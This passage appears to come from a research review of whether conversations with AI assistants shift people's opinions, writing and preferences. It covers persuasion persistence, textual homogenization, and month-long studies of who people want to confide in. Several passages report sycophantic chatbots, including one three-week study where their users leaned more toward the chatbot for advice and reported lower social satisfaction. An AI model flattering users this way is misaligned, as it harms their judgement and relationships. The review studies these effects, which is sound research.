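After a month, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the UK study, and about a third of the effect remained in the election experiment. If the UK effect faded at a constant rate, half of it would be gone after about three weeks, and equally effective weekly conversations would eventually add up to about five times the effect of a single one. The UK study had only one follow-up, so the effect may instead have dropped quickly and then levelled off. None of these experiments repeated the persuasion over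 weeks, so how its effects accumulate is unknown.

For reasoned dialogue, this evidence contradicts the prediction that people move away from views they reject. A minority may still have moved away without this showing in the average, and a patient chatbot is very different from a hostile post by a political opponent. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real campaigns. People may also avoid such conversations when they have a choice, since participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over ones that challenged them.

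### Whether people become more alike

There is stronger evidence that AI assistants reduce variety in what people write than in what they like. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites studies in which people who wrote with a language model produced texts that were more alike in style, even when the models came from different companies. Competition between assistants may therefore not restore variety. The paper also cites research finding that students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to the model's text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale. The convergence may therefore be greatest among less confident writers.

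*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes how homogenization could reinforce itself. It argues that language models favour common patterns because they predict likely words, and that people then absorb these patterns into their own language. If later models were trained on that language, the result would be a verbal version of the winner lock-in in Wei and colleagues' model. The paper doesn't measure any change in people.

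People who write with the same AI assistant can produce similar texts without developing similar tastes. For example, if ten people use the same tool to polish their letters, the letters become more alike even if none of the ten prefers the tool's style. Researchers could test for a change in the writers by checking whether the letters they write without the tool still resemble one another.

Decisions also became slightly more alike in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. If the two groups were equal in size and the spread within each stayed the same, the narrower gap between them would reduce the overall variance of choices by about 10%. Some of this convergence came from more people getting closer to the correct answer, which isn't harmful.

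Human participation may help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites a 2026 experiment by Shiiku and coauthors in which networks of participants revised stories. Networks of only AI systems lost diversity, while those that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. In preliminary results by Gaubert and coauthors, opinions also ended up less polarized in mixed networks. People in these networks may play a similar role to the fixed human-made data that prevents lock-in in Wei and colleagues' model.

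The evidence supports the prediction for texts written with AI, but only weakly for decisions. None of these studies measured whether people's tastes converged. No experiment on people has tested the full loop, in which a model learns from people it has already influenced.

### Preferences after weeks of use

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the study, participants rated separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a person to talk to about personal issues.

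| Daily topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Across all participants, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People who discussed non-personal matters with the chatbot every day hardly changed, so contact alone doesn't explain the change.

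The groups in the first and last rows already differed by 11 percentage points at the start. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a difference. Dropouts and exclusions may have contributed, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis. Shi and colleagues controlled for initial preferences, but the imbalance makes the size of the effect less certain. The study also had no group without AI.

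Two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues are a stronger test of the update rules. Participants first chose whether to share a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute chat, so many did not get the partner they had chosen. Among the 944 people in the analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The assigned partner affected people's next choice regardless of their first one.

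Biased assimilation doesn't predict this result, because if a person and an AI are opposite ends of one scale, the partner shouldn't matter. Mere exposure does predict it, because in that model people move towards whatever they experienced. Operant conditioning also predicts it, because participants found the AI clearly more supportive than they had expected.

But this may be a change in belief rather than in taste. Someone who always wanted a patient listener may have discovered that an AI can be one. In the models' terms, the person's preference vector would be unchanged, and only their belief about the item vector would be different. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to measure both what people want from a conversation and whom they would choose for it.

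In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants were still more inclined to seek advice from close friends and family than from their chatbot. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) for users of the sycophantic chatbot than for users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also reported lower satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. The gap in advice-seeking shrank early and then stayed about the same, which looks more like approaching a fixed point than runaway growth.

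*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks and felt less attracted to it over time. The same paper describes a 12-week study of the companion app Replika that had only 28 participants.

AI developers can observe much longer use, but counts of conversations don't show how people change. For example, industry reports that Shi and colleagues cite classify about 3% of conversations with general-purpose assistants as emotional support, but that figure only describes what people use assistants for at one time.

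There is evidence that people who use AI assistants change, over about a month, whom they say they want to confide in. It is less clear whether they act on this, since Shi and colleagues relied on self-reports and Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others. None of the recent randomized studies covered here ran for longer than 28 days, and none measured whether people came to like the music, films, recipes or ideas that an assistant usually suggests. The prediction that people's tastes converge on an assistant's usual suggestions therefore remains untested.
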